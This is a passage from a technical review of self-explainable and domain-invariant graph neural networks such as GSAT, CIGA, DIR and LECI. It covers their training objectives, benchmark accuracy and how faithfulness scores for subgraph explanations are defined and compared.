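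GISST multiplies each edge by its score instead of randomly keeping or dropping it. Its extractor is also much simpler, because an edge's score depends only on the input features of the two nodes it joins. If those features record only the element, every carbon–carbon bond in the molecule gets the same score, whichever ring it belongs to. To explain a single prediction, Lin and colleagues use the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, which is much like a post-hoc method.

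The user sees only the edges whose scores exceed a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges. If the extractor scores every edge either 0 or 1, the classifier receives exactly the edges that the user sees. But some designs set the lower score above 0, and many produce soft scores. In both cases, the classifier still receives the low-scored edges at reduced weight and may use them. A later section discusses this leak.

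### What the training objectives reward

Accuracy alone gives the extractor no reason to be selective. It could give every edge a score of 1, which would turn the design into an ordinary GNN with the whole molecule as its explanation. Most designs therefore add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The simplest is the size penalty of SMGNN, which Tai and colleagues define through the total of the scores:

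$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E} p_{uv}$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An edge keeps a high score only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

GISST adds an entropy term. In the per-edge form given by Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, who also prove what such objectives select under ideal conditions, it minimises

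$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\left[\lambda_1\, p_{uv} + \lambda_2\, H(p_{uv})\right]$$

Here $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of a score, which is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. Both papers print the entropy term with the opposite sign, but the sign shown here is needed to push scores towards 0 or 1, as Lin and colleagues describe. GNNExplainer uses the same two penalties, but GISST trains the network's weights along with the scores. GISST also applies both penalties to its scores for node features.

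GSAT limits information instead of size. Miao and colleagues object to size limits because the relevant part of a graph can be small, large or scattered. In their example of solubility, a single chlorine atom can make a molecule less soluble, but so can a group of ten carbons. They start from the information bottleneck, a principle that favours a selection $R$ with as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the input $G$:

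$$\max_{R}\ I(R;Y) - \beta\, I(R;G)$$

$I$ is mutual information. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so GSAT replaces the first with the classifier's cross-entropy and the second with an upper bound. The bound compares the extractor's scores with a fixed prior, under which every edge survives with the same probability $r$. The objective to minimise becomes

$$\mathcal{L} + \beta\sum_{(u,v)\in E} D(p_{uv}) \qquad \text{where} \qquad D(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

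The default value of $r$ is 0.7. The table shows the value of each penalty for one edge, before multiplying by the penalty's strength and, for the first two penalties, dividing by the number of edges.

| Relevance score | Size penalty | Entropy penalty | GSAT penalty, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 |

The GSAT penalty pushes an unneeded edge's score towards 0.7 rather than 0. An edge that survives with probability 0.7 in every graph carries no information about any particular graph, so its penalty is zero. Raising the score from 0.7 to 1 reduces the total loss only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than $0.36\beta$. Lowering the score to 0, which removes the edge, adds a penalty more than three times as large, so training favours removal only when the edge badly harms the predictions.

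A threshold of 0.5 could return the entire molecule, because even the irrelevant bonds score near 0.7. Miao and colleagues therefore rank the edges by score and take the top ones, and the user decides how many to include. They found that results were generally stable for $r$ between 0.5 and 0.9, and often worse or more variable when $r$ was close to 0. Replacing the coin tosses with plain soft scores hurt the results more than dropping the penalty did.

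The GSAT paper proves that the information bottleneck picks out the right subgraph under certain assumptions. The label must be an invertible function of the subgraph, plus noise unrelated to the graph. This is a strong condition because the label, apart from the noise, must also determine the subgraph. The condition fails if either a nitro or an amino group can make a molecule mutagenic, because the label doesn't reveal which one is present. The proof also applies only to the ideal objective, whereas GSAT minimises a bound on it.

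CAL, by Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, trains the complement as well as the explanation. Each edge and each node gets two scores that add up to 1, one for its share in the explanation and the other for its share in the complement. Separate GNN layers turn the two weighted graphs into vectors $h_R$ and $h_C$. The loss has three parts, and the weights $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the last two:

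$$\mathcal{L}_R + a\,\mathcal{L}_C + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$$

The first is the cross-entropy of the prediction from the explanation. The second is the divergence between a uniform distribution and the prediction from the complement, so it is zero when the complement gives no information about the label. With two classes, if the prediction from the complement gives one class a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.51. The third is an intervention, in which CAL adds $h_R$ to the complement vector of another training graph and requires the classifier to predict the original label from the sum. If most mutagenic molecules in the training data contain several carbon rings, this step pairs a nitro group with the surroundings of molecules without carbon rings. Sui and colleagues mix vectors instead of molecules because joining arbitrary fragments would break the rules of chemical bonding.

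None of the three terms directly penalises a large explanation. Sui and colleagues argue that the explanation won't grow to the full graph because the causal part shares more information with the label than the full graph does. That can't be literally true, since the full graph contains the causal part. A real classifier may still learn more easily from a part with less noise, which could keep the explanation small in practice but doesn't guarantee it.

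Other models compare graphs with learned prototypes. ProtGNN, for example, learns typical patterns for each class and bases its prediction on how closely an informative subgraph of the input resembles them.

### Accuracy and planted motifs

Supporters of built-in explanations need to show that the design doesn't reduce accuracy much and that the extractor finds the right subgraph. Miao and colleagues tested both, using a GIN as the underlying network. In the table, recovery is the AUC-ROC for the edges of the known explanation, where 100 is perfect and 50 is random. Spurious-Motif is a synthetic dataset with three classes, in which both the motif and the base graph are correlated with the label during training. A setting from 0.5 to 0.9 controls the strength of the base graph's correlation.

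| Dataset | Recovery, best post-hoc method | Recovery, GSAT | Accuracy, ordinary GIN | Accuracy, GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 92.5 (GraphMask) | 98.7 | not given | not given |
| MUTAG | 62.2 (GraphMask) | 99.6 | not given | not given |
| MNIST superpixels | 73.1 (GraphMask) | 83.4 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.5 | 72.1 (GraphMask) | 78.5 | 39.9 | 52.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.9 | 72.3 (PGExplainer) | 72.0 | 38.6 | 44.2 |

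GSAT and the ordinary GIN scored within a quarter of a point of each other on SST2 and on the molecule dataset MolHIV. These 2022 results were good evidence that built-in explanations needn't reduce accuracy. GSAT's explanations were also more stable than PGExplainer's. Over ten runs on MUTAG, the standard deviation of recovery was 0.5 points for GSAT and 17.1 for PGExplainer.

The recovery figures are weaker evidence for faithfulness than they look, because the methods explained different networks. The post-hoc methods explained an ordinary GIN, which was right less than 40% of the time on Spurious-Motif, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time. That network probably didn't rely much on the motif, in which case a faithful explanation of it should have scored badly. The variation between runs is also ambiguous, because each run explained a newly trained network that may have relied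 on different edges.

Another result from the same experiments complicates the argument from design. GSAT can start from a trained GNN and fine-tune it, which might suit a lender who already has a working model, although the explanation then describes the altered network. On Spurious-Motif at strength 0.9, the fine-tuned version raised recovery from 72.0 to 83.6, but its accuracy was only 39.7%. The extractor ranked the motif's edges well above the others, yet the predictions were hardly better than guesses. Either the classifier couldn't recognize the motif, or it relied on the rest of the graph, which it still received at reduced weight.

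The older GISST results are similar, with good accuracy and plausible explanations. Lin and colleagues report that GISST was 78.6% accurate on Mutagenicity, compared with 77.7% for a GCN and 80.4% for GAT, a network with attention weights. On four synthetic datasets, an average of 77.2% of the edges that GISST selected belonged to the planted motif, compared with 56.8% for GNNExplainer and 72.5% for plain gradients. However, they didn't tune GNNExplainer, and it did slightly better than GISST on one of the four datasets.

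CAL helps most when the training data is biased. Sui and colleagues built graphs from four motifs and two kinds of base, and attached 90% of the house motifs in the training data to a tree. On an unbiased test set, CAL raised the accuracy of a GIN from 89.6% to 95.3%. When the training data had no such bias, the gain was 0.2 points. CAL improved all three GNNs they tried on eight real datasets, but often by less than the variation between test runs. On MUTAG, the GIN went from 89.4% to 89.9%, with a standard deviation of about eight points. They support the explanations with pictures of the highlighted subgraphs rather than a score.

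Newer comparisons show that accuracy depends a good deal on the design and its settings. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained three models in the normal way. On MNIST superpixels, GSAT reached 94.7% and SMGNN 89.9%, but DIR, a domain-invariant design that the next section describes, averaged only 41.8%. On their version of SST2, the three were within about a point of each other. Tai and colleagues varied the strength of SMGNN's size penalty on BA-2Motifs. Accuracy stayed around 95% to 97% under weak penalties, but stronger penalties, which favor smaller explanations, lowered it to about 93% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 81% at $\beta = 1$.

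### Explaining whole classes

Each explanation so far covers one prediction, and checking thousands of them takes a lot of expert work. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents GraphOracle, which instead lists subgraphs that characterise each class.

It doesn't have the form $g(e(G))$. Before training, it collects fragments from the dataset by random walks that start at well-connected nodes. A GIN then computes a vector $z_G$ for each whole graph and a vector $z_S$ for each fragment, and GraphOracle measures their similarity as

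$$\psi(z_G, z_S) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G - z_S\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 when the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\theta$. The classifier receives only the list of similarities, one per fragment, and passes it through fully connected layers. Liu and colleagues treat the weights of the last layer as the importance of each fragment for each class. An entropy term in the training loss encourages a clear association between each fragment and one class. On MUTAG, the highest-weighted fragment for mutagenic molecules was the NO2 group.

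The design doesn't guarantee this reading of the weights, because the experiments mostly use two fully connected layers, and the first mixes all the similarities before they reach the last. The evidence for faithfulness therefore has to come from a masking test. Liu and colleagues picked the fragments whose weights differed most between classes and either removed their similarities from the classifier's input or kept only those. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, in the probability of the correct class on MUTAG when a quarter of the fragments or prototypes are selected. PGIB is another prototype model.

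| Method | Selected quarter removed | Only selected quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| GraphOracle | 32.4 | 0.2 |
| ProtGNN | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| PGIB | 0.3 | 21.5 |

The columns are versions of fidelity plus (higher is better) and fidelity minus (lower is better), and only GraphOracle does well on both. Its lead was smaller on BA-2Motifs, where the drops were about 18 and 6 points. PGIB does poorly because its classifier also receives a vector computed from each graph's own subgraph. The test is therefore evidence against its prototypes as descriptions of a class, but not necessarily against its explanations of single predictions.

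Masking the similarities also avoids broken molecules, but it tests less than deletion does. Removing the similarity to NO2 leaves the nitro group in the molecule, where it still affects $z_G$ and, through it, every other similarity. The test therefore shows that GraphOracle's predictions depend on certain similarities, but not that they depend on the corresponding fragments being present in the graph.

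Liu and colleagues also compared accuracy with ordinary GNNs. On MUTAG, GraphOracle reached 91.0% and a GIN 88.0%, but the test set has only about 20 molecules, so a single molecule changes accuracy by around five points. Mutagenicity is more than twenty times larger, and there the GIN reached 81.9%, ProtGNN 80.4%, GraphOracle 76.1% and PGIB 75.0%. GraphOracle's explanations therefore came with a loss of almost six points on this dataset, though Rudin may be right that such a trade-off is not inevitable.

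## The case for training the explanation to hold across domains

A self-explainable GNN can test well even when its extractor selects the wrong part of a graph. If most mutagenic molecules in the training data share an irrelevant ring, the extractor may select that ring, and the classifier will predict well from it until it is given molecules from another source. The explanation would accurately show what the network used, but it would not help a chemist. A domain, or environment, is a group of data with a common source or incidental property, such as molecules measured in one laboratory test. To avoid this problem, researchers who build domain-invariant GNNs train the extractor to select the subgraph whose link to the label holds in every domain.

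### Invariant and spurious subgraphs

The approach rests on an assumption about the data. Each graph consists of an invariant subgraph $R^*$, which determines the label $Y$, and a spurious remainder $C^*$, which varies with the domain. The remainder may look different in the test data, but

$$P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid R^*) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid R^*)$$

The star marks the true division of the graph, and the unstarred $R$ and $C$ are the explanation and complement that a trained extractor produces. Training aims to make $R$ equal $R^*$.

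Motif2 satisfies the assumption because the motif (a house, cycle or crane) determines the label and only the base changes between training and test. The new base is a Dorogovtsev-Mendes graph, a random graph that grows by joining each new node to both ends of an existing edge. A network that relies on the motif alone should perform as well on this base as on the training bases.

In other data, the remainder can be correlated with the label. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds versions of the motif data in which either the motif or the label determines the size of the base with a probability of 0.9. If the label influences the remainder, the remainder can contain information about the label that the motif lacks. Training only for accuracy then encourages the network to use that information.

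Supporters of this view expect the invariant subgraph to solve two problems at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, define an invariant GNN as one that minimises the loss in its worst domain:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{d}\ \text{loss}_d(f)$$

where $d$ runs over all domains, including unseen ones. If the extractor recovers $R^*$, ordinary training of the classifier is enough to reach this goal, because the relation between $R^*$ and the label is the same everywhere. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, add that the same subgraph is the right explanation, since an explanation built on shortcuts hardly reveals what determines the label.

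Training the explanation to hold across domains makes plausibility the target. In the literature, as Azzolin and colleagues describe it, the extractor should recover the truly invariant subgraph as closely as possible. If the argument from design holds and the classifier uses only the selected subgraph, a correct selection should also be faithful.

The approach also requires training data in which the shortcut sometimes fails. In the ADRB2 data, the charged nitrogen group alone was almost enough to identify the binders. If that had been true in every domain, comparing domains would not have exposed the shortcut. Chen and colleagues accept that a model cannot generalize to new domains without some assumption about how domains differ.

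### DIR: swapping the remainder

DIR, Wu and colleagues' method, creates its own variation and needs no domain labels. Its extractor runs a GNN over each whole training graph and scores each edge by how well the vectors of its two nodes match. It keeps a fixed share of the edges, such as the top 40%, as the explanation. A second GNN turns the explanation and the remaining edges into separate vectors, and a separate classifier predicts the label from each.

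Next, DIR pairs the explanation with complements from other training graphs while the label stays "house". It doesn't join the graphs. Instead, it converts the complement's score for each class to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the explanation's score by it. If $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the average loss when complement $s$ is swapped in, the extractor and the main classifier minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_s[\mathcal{L}_s] + \lambda\,\text{Var}_s(\mathcal{L}_s)$$

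Losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 with three complements have the same mean as three losses of 0.4, but their variance is 0.08 instead of 0, so the second term is lower for the equal losses. If the extractor had selected the tree, the motifs would be in the complements. The variance would then be high, because swapping in a crane would push the prediction towards the wrong label and swapping in another house would not.

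DIR trains the complement's classifier with a separate loss that doesn't affect the other parts. After training, it drops this classifier and predicts from the explanation alone. DIR's swap resembles the mixing step in CAL. DIR both intervenes against spurious correlations and searches for stable subgraphs, although *Context-aware Graph Causality Inference for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) puts methods that do these in separate groups, with CAL in the first.

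On Spurious-Motif, DIR was 47.0% accurate when the training data had no bias, compared with 43.0% for an ordinary GNN. When 90% of the examples of each motif were attached to one kind of base, DIR was 39.9% accurate and the ordinary GNN 33.6%. Averaged over all four levels of bias, the variance penalty accounted for only about 1.6 points of the gain and the rest of the design for about 3.6. DIR's explanations were better than those of the competing designs but still poor. On average, only 1.3 of the five highest-scored edges belonged to the motif when there was no bias, and about one did under the strongest bias.

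### CIGA: comparing graphs of the same class

Chen and colleagues start their method, CIGA, from the ideal objective

$$\max\ I(R;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \perp D$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $D$ is the domain and $\perp$ means statistically independent. They assume that domain labels are unavailable, because labelling graphs by domain usually takes expert knowledge, so they need a substitute for the constraint. Two graphs of the same class from different domains have the invariant subgraph in common, while their remainders tend to differ. CIGA therefore trains the extractor to select subgraphs that resemble those from the same class and differ from those of other classes.

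For each graph, CIGA draws another with the same label and $M$ graphs with different labels. The extractor selects subgraphs $R$, $\tilde{R}$ and $R_1, \dots, R_M$ from them, and a GNN turns these into vectors $h$. With $\phi$ as a measure of similarity between two vectors, CIGA adds this contrastive loss to the usual classification loss:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(h_R,\,h_{\tilde{R}})}}{e^{\phi(h_R,\,h_{\tilde{R}})} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\phi(h_R,\,h_{R_i})}}$$

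If a selected house has a similarity of 2 to another selected house and 0 to both a cycle and a crane, the loss is 0.24. If the extractor also selects the tree beneath the house, and the crane hangs from a similar tree, the similarity to the crane might rise to 2. The loss would then be 0.76, so training discourages selecting the tree.

The similarity requirement doesn't limit the size of the explanation, so the whole graph is a possible solution. The first version of CIGA fixes the size in advance. The second adds a reward when the rest of the graph predicts the label, as long as the explanation predicts it at least as well. Chen and colleagues reason that when a spurious part enters the explanation, the rest of the graph loses whatever information that part held about the label, so the reward should push the part back out.

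CIGA rewards making the complement informative about the label, whereas CAL trains the complement to be uninformative. CIGA's reward makes sense if the part of the graph outside the motif is correlated with the label. If it isn't, the complement can be informative only by containing pieces of the motif, so the reward could move those pieces out of the explanation.

Chen and colleagues prove that any solution to their objective is an invariant GNN if several conditions hold. For example, the process that generates the graphs must be invertible, the training domains must be equally represented, and graphs with the same label must vary less in their invariant factors than in their spurious ones. The proof applies to the ideal objective, but CIGA optimizes approximations to it.

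On another version of Spurious-Motif with a bias of 90%, the second version of CIGA reached 63.4%, an ordinary GNN 49.6% and DIR 41.9%. An ordinary GNN trained on randomly shuffled data, with no shift between training and test, reached 88.7%, so CIGA closed about a third of the gap between the two ordinary GNNs. The gain was much smaller on molecules from new laboratory tests, where CIGA raised the AUC-ROC from 71.8 to 73.2, while training on shuffled data gave 85.6.

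### LECI: two adversaries

Gui and colleagues object that methods without domain labels rely on assumptions that can be harder to satisfy than the need for labels. Simple groupings, by graph size or by a molecule's ring skeleton, often supply usable ones. Their method, LECI, uses such labels to train two additional networks called discriminators. One predicts the domain from the explanation, and the other predicts the label from the complement. The extractor learns to make both fail:

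$$\min_{e,\,g}\ \max_{q_1,\,q_2}\ \mathcal{L}_Y(R) - \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_D(R) - \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_Y(C)$$

Here $e$ is the extractor, $g$ is the classifier, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the discriminators. The cross-entropy is $\mathcal{L}_Y(R)$ for the classifier, $\mathcal{L}_D(R)$ for the domain discriminator, and $\mathcal{L}_Y(C)$ for the label discriminator.

LECI takes its edge selection from GSAT. Suppose a Motif2 graph has a house motif attached to a ladder, and the explanation includes some of the rungs. The domain discriminator can then use the rungs to recognise the domain. LECI reverses that discriminator's gradient before passing it to the extractor, which lowers the rungs' scores. If one wall of the house is in the complement, the label discriminator can use it to predict "house", and its reversed gradient raises the wall's score. These gradients are of little use until the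 discriminators predict well, so LECI trains the discriminators first and introduces the reversed gradients later.

Each requirement has a trivial solution on its own. A single edge of the house may carry no information about the domain, and a complement with no edges carries none about the label. Gui and colleagues prove that if the remainder is independent of the label, the two requirements together select exactly $R^*$. If the remainder is correlated with the label, the result still holds as long as the domain requirement takes priority. In their experiments on motifs with unseen bases, the basic network was 58.4% accurate. Adding only the label discriminator raised accuracy to 62.1%, adding only the domain discriminator raised it to 64.0%, and adding both raised it to 84.6%.

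The proof assumes that every piece of the remainder is associated with the domain, but real molecules can easily violate this assumption. A carbon chain that is equally common in all domains and has no effect on the label could enter the explanation without helping either discriminator, so nothing in the objective would remove it.

### Newer objectives

Recent methods mostly still assume an invariant subgraph but change how training finds it. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) removes spurious edges under a limit on the pruned graph's size, instead of picking out the invariant ones. The proof takes a pruned graph that is larger than $R^*$ but doesn't contain it, and replaces a part the same size as $R^*$ with $R^*$. By assumption, $R^*$ is more informative about the label than the remainder is, so the loss falls while the size stays the same.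 The best pruned graph must therefore contain $R^*$. If the limit is too tight, however, pruning removes part of $R^*$. Because the argument requires a pruned graph larger than $R^*$, the explanation will probably include surplus edges and fail strict necessity.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) bases its objective on the stability of the invariant subgraph's distribution, rather than on invariant risk minimization, an older principle that seeks features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) extends the search for invariant subgraphs to graphs that change over time. It scores edges by their position and history, and assumes that once the selected sequence of subgraphs is known, the rest of the graph adds no information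 about the label.

### How researchers measure success

The usual test is accuracy in new domains. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 11 datasets with 51 ways of splitting them into training and test data. It distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the label doesn't, from concept shift, in which a correlation with the label changes. In the coloured digits, covariate shift means the test digits have a colour absent from training. Under concept shift, each colour mostly goes with one digit in the training data and with no particular digit in the test data.

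Under these shifts, an ordinary GNN's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 68.7% on motifs with a new kind of base, and from 78.0% to 28.6% on digits with a new colour. In the benchmark's early results, most special training methods performed about as well as ordinary training. DIR did better under some concept shifts but usually not under covariate shift.

GSAT also appears in these comparisons, although it is a self-explainable GNN and uses no domain labels. Its penalty on information from the input should remove spurious parts as well as irrelevant ones. Azzolin and colleagues list it under both headings. The table shows results from the LECI experiments under covariate shift. The first three columns give accuracy, and the last gives AUC-ROC for predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV.

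| Method | Motifs, new bases | Digits, new colour | SST2, longer sentences | HIV, new ring skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.9 | 26.6 | 80.4 | 70.4 |
| DIR | 34.4 | 22.5 | 81.5 | 68.6 |
| CIGA | 37.8 | 25.1 | 81.2 | 71.5 |
| GSAT | 62.3 | 35.0 | 80.5 | 71.4 |
| LECI | 84.6 | 51.8 | 83.4 | 74.4 |

LECI scores highest in every comparison, but its lead is much smaller on the real data. DIR and CIGA barely beat guessing among the three classes on the motifs. Yet the original benchmark paper reported 61.5% for DIR on the same task, so tuning or implementation evidently matters a lot. The choice of validation data also matters, since DIR scored 77.7% on SST2 when the team chose its settings on familiar domains and 81.5% when they used an unfamiliar one, a larger difference than that between most of the methods.

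The second measure is overlap with the known motif. Azzolin and colleagues use weighted intersection over union, which in its usual form is

$$\frac{\sum_{(u,v)} \min(p_{uv},\,t_{uv})}{\sum_{(u,v)} \max(p_{uv},\,t_{uv})}$$

where $p_{uv}$ is an edge's relevance score and $t_{uv}$ is 1 for edges of the motif and 0 for all others. In a graph of 30 edges, if the six edges of a house score 0.9 and the rest score 0.2, the overlap is 5.4/10.8, or 0.5. A score of 1 for every edge would give 0.2. On Motif2, CIGA and GSAT reached only about 0.25. The measure also ignores node features, so an extractor could select exactly the right patches of a digit and still pass their misleading colour to the classifier. LECI addresses this with a separate step that filters domain information out of the features.

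Overlap with the motif evaluates only the extractor, and accuracy covers only the domains in the test set, so neither measure shows whether the classifier ignores the rest of the graph. A test of sufficiency would check this directly. Azzolin and colleagues found that research on domain-invariant GNNs neglects such tests, and they proved that even a perfectly selected subgraph doesn't make the prediction invariant unless the subgraph is also sufficient.

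## Do faithfulness scores measure the same thing?

Several sufficiency scores test whether a classifier ignores the graph outside the explanation, including fidelity minus, robust fidelity minus and the probability of sufficiency. Azzolin and colleagues complain that the literature offers little guidance on which to use. The choice matters because the scores can disagree completely. Some necessity scores also fail to detect surplus edges.

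### A common template

Azzolin and colleagues fit seven existing scores into one template with three settings. A divergence $d$ measures how far the network's output moves when an altered graph $G'$ replaces $G$. A distribution $p_R$ supplies altered graphs that all contain the explanation $R$, so only the complement changes. A distribution $p_C$ supplies altered graphs that all contain the complement $C$, so only the explanation changes. The two degrees are averages:

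$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\left[d(G, G')\right] \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\left[d(G, G')\right]$$

A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec.

For fidelity minus, $d$ is the absolute difference in the probability of the predicted label, and $p_R$ puts all its weight on the graph in which only $R$ remains, so the average is just $|f(G) - f(R)|$. The usual definition omits the absolute value, so a subgraph that raises the probability gets a negative score. Robust fidelity plus uses the same $d$, but its $p_C$ covers every graph that can result from deleting each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha$. GraphXAI's unfaithfulness uses the KL divergence as $d$ and sets the features of the complement to zero.

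Suf and Nec point in opposite directions and may have no upper limit, so Azzolin and colleagues convert them to numbers between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and take the harmonic mean:

$$S = e^{-\text{Suf}} \qquad N = 1 - e^{-\text{Nec}} \qquad \text{Faith} = \frac{2SN}{S+N}$$

Suppose a network with two labels gives a molecule a toxicity probability of 0.90. Changing the complement lowers it to 0.85, and changing the explanation lowers it to 0.65. The paper's experiments use the L1 divergence, which adds up the absolute changes over all labels. The probability of "not toxic" rises by as much as that of "toxic" falls, so Suf is 0.1 and Nec is 0.5. This gives $S = 0.90$ and $N = 0.39$. The combined score is their harmonic mean, 0.55, which is closer to the lower value than their ordinary average of 0.65. High sufficiency therefore can't easily make up for poor necessity when an explanation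 is large.

The combined score can't reach 1 if the divergence has a maximum. For a divergence between 0 and 1, such as the difference in one label's probability, $N$ is at most $1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$ and the combined score is at most 0.77, even for a perfect explanation. The L1 divergence runs from 0 to 2 unless it is halved, and the paper's appendix doesn't mention halving, so the highest possible combined score in its tables is probably about 0.93. In either case, a score of 0.60 doesn't mean an explanation is 60% faithful.

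The score also depends on the choice of divergence. Replacing L1 in the example with the difference in the predicted label's probability halves Suf and Nec to 0.05 and 0.25, and the combined score falls from 0.55 to 0.36. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes an older combination, the characterization score, which is a weighted harmonic mean of fidelity plus and one minus fidelity minus. With equal weights, it would give this molecule 0.40. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated against each other, so they keep their settings fixed within each comparison.

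### How far two scores can differ

A difference in scale alone would be harmless, but the scores can also disagree on which explanations are good. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that, for a suitable network and graph, changing only $p_R$ can change the sufficiency of the same explanation by the full range of $d$, and changing only $p_C$ can do the same to its necessity.

The proof starts with an explanation that is perfectly sufficient under one $p_R$, meaning none of the altered graphs changes the output. If some other graph contains the explanation but gets a completely different prediction, a second $p_R$ can assign that graph probability 1. Suf is then zero under the first distribution and as large as possible under the second.

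Deleting the part of a graph outside the explanation can give a very different score from replacing it. For example, suppose a network gives a toxicity probability of 0.97 to molecules with more nitro than amino groups and 0.03 to all others. A molecule has one nitro group and no amino groups, and the explanation is the nitro group. Deleting everything else leaves the output at 0.97, so fidelity minus is a perfect 0. Replacing everything else with parts of another molecule that has two amino groups lowers the output to 0.03, a change of 0.94. Deletion outside the explanation can't show that the network compares the two counts, because this molecule has no amino groups to delete.

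Necessity scores can diverge in the same way. For the earlier molecule with two nitrobenzene structures, deleting an explanation that contains both lowers the output by 0.94, but deleting any single bond doesn't change the output.

Proposition 1 shows only that large gaps are possible under the worst choice of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues reply that, in practice, unfaithfulness, fidelity minus and robust fidelity minus test graphs that overlap little or not at all.

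Changing the divergence usually matters less than changing the distribution. A proper divergence between two full lists of label probabilities is zero exactly when the lists are identical, so all proper divergences agree on which explanations are perfectly sufficient. The difference in one label's probability isn't a proper divergence, because it can be zero when the other probabilities change. If the probabilities for house, cycle and crane go from 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, the probability of "house" stays the same, but the L1 divergence is 0.8.

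### Reordering three networks

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether rankings change in practice by training LECI, GSAT and CIGA on Motif2 and measuring the sufficiency of their explanations under two versions of $p_R$. The first only deletes random edges from the complement, while the second also replaces the complement with that of another graph from the same set, attached by random edges. The table gives $S$ as a percentage, with the variation over five training runs.

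| Network | Familiar bases, swaps and deletions | Familiar bases, deletions only | New bases, swaps and deletions | New bases, deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

On familiar bases, LECI scores highest when swaps are allowed and GSAT scores highest when they aren't. On new bases, the order of CIGA and LECI depends on whether swaps are allowed. Most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so the evidence that the rankings really change is weak. With or without swaps, CIGA is last on familiar bases and GSAT is last on new ones.

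The rankings were more stable on two other datasets. On motif graphs whose bases grow larger in the test data, the choice of $p_R$ didn't change the ranking. On the coloured digits, the ranking was LECI, GSAT, CIGA in all four comparisons, although the scores varied a lot. With familiar colours, for example, CIGA scored 30 with swaps and 43 without. Going from familiar to new bases changed the ranking on both motif datasets, but that comparison changes the graphs being explained as well as the perturbations.

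CIGA's score of 85 on new bases also shows that sufficiency means little alone, since CIGA classified only 46% of those graphs correctly. A network that gives nearly the same output for every graph would have almost perfect sufficiency with any explanation, because changing the complement would barely change the output. Low necessity would reveal such a network, if the necessity score works.

### Why some necessity scores miss surplus edges

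An explanation's necessity should fall as irrelevant edges are added. According to Proposition 2, fidelity+, the probability of necessity and robust fidelity+ don't behave this way.

The simplest case is a line of nodes in which each passes messages to the one before it:

$$u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow u_3 \leftarrow \dots \leftarrow u_n$$

A one-layer GNN predicts the label of $u_1$, the node at one end of a line. Only the message from $u_2$ can reach $u_1$ in one round, so the edge between them is the only relevant one. A perfect explanation contains only that edge, whereas including the whole line makes an explanation bad.

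Fidelity plus gives the two explanations the same score, because deleting either one leaves $u_1$ with no neighbours. The probability of necessity involves the same deletion when the relevance scores are all 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish the explanations either.

Under robust fidelity plus, which deletes edges independently, the edge from $u_2$ disappears with probability $\alpha$ whether the explanation has one edge or a hundred. More generally, if an explanation contains $r$ relevant edges, the chance of deleting at least one of them is

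$$1 - (1-\alpha)^r$$

Deleting irrelevant edges doesn't change the output, so the score doesn't depend on them and their number doesn't appear in this expression. The published proof uses the total number of edges in the graph as the exponent, but only the relevant edges should count.

### A fixed number of deletions

The repair is to delete exactly $b$ edges from the explanation, chosen at random. Irrelevant edges then compete with relevant ones for a limited number of deletions. With $|R|$ as the number of edges in the explanation, the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge becomes

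$$1 - \binom{|R|-r}{b}\Big/\binom{|R|}{b}$$

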